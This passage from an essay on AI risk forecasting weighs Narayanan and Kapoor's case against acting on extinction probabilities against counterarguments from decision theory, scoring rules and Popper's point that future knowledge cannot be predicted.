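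Researchers could run such a test on ordinary rare events, like whether a particular bank will fail next month. It would show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not who is right about the risk of extinction from AI. The tournament gives no reason to assume that the skill transfers, because forecasters' accuracy on its short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. The lack of comparable cases is therefore the strong part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and it doesn't depend on the arithmetic.

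### Deciding without a reliable number

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by Scott Alexander, defends giving probabilities for events that happen only once, mainly because they communicate more precisely than words. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but percentages can express how different they are. A probability doesn't have to reflect how much the speaker knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and people can ask what the number is based on.

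Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle. They object to governments acting on such forecasts, because governments owe people reasons when they restrict what people may do. They also doubt that officials interpret the numbers the same way. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

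A government still has to decide, and each decision makes more sense at some probabilities than at others. Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1% (1 ÷ (0.1 × 10,000)). A government that rejects the rule because nobody can supply a reliable number makes the same choice as one that believes the chance is below 0.1%. Both of the tournament's medians are above 0.1%.

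Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. In the comments on the essay, on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, the reader Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

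The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, we build a technology humanity might not survive. The argument needs only a rough lower limit on that probability, which is easier to defend than an estimate. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning because, when the possible loss is billions of lives, almost any probability justifies almost any measure, so the conclusion rests on a number with little evidence behind it.

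*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends deciding without probabilities, by proposing options, criticizing them in proportion to the stakes, and choosing whichever holds up best. Committees often work like this, and it shows reasons that a number leaves out. The choice still implies a range of probabilities, as the safety rule does, but nobody has to claim to know where in that range the truth lies.

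Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that scoring rules push estimates upward is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who finds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and a 2% chance equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the lower figure. That is also the right number for a decision, because about one in 100 such situations would end in disaster. But a reader can't tell from the 1% alone that it averages two incompatible views, or that evidence favoring either one would change it greatly.

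Another of the essay's readers argued that the chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to define than the chance of an asteroid impact. An impact probability has a clear meaning if we assume nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because people are building it and working to make it controllable at the same time. A single figure such as "3% by 2100" therefore combines the danger with a guess about how well people will respond. Separate estimates for different policies would be more useful, even if each were rough.

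### Popper and knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that part of the future is unpredictable in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. AI progress is largely a growth of knowledge, so the argument seems to apply to it directly.

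Popper's argument certainly rules out forecasts of what will be discovered. Nobody in 2025 could have written down the training method that a laboratory would invent in 2027. But it doesn't rule out forecasts of when something will be discovered or how often discoveries will come. On the question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems, Murphy and colleagues report that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The experts could make that forecast without knowing how to prove anything. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in November AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts had the direction right but the timing much too late. Popper accepted that theories could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

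A rate of progress is easier to predict when it depends on many discoveries. Suppose that AGI needs 20 modest advances, which arrive at random at an average of two a year. The expected wait is 10 years, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If AGI instead needs a single large advance of a kind that arrives on average once in 10 years, the expected wait is the same, but there is about a one-in-four chance that it will be under 3 years and about the same chance that it will be over 13. Trend lines work because many small improvements contribute to them. A date for AGI is much less certain if AGI depends on one missing idea, and forecasters disagree about whether it does.

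Popper's argument applies most strongly to forecasts of extinction. The probability of extinction depends on what a system more capable than any today could invent, and on what defenses people or other AI systems would have invented by then. Both depend on the content of future knowledge, which can't be predicted from growth rates.
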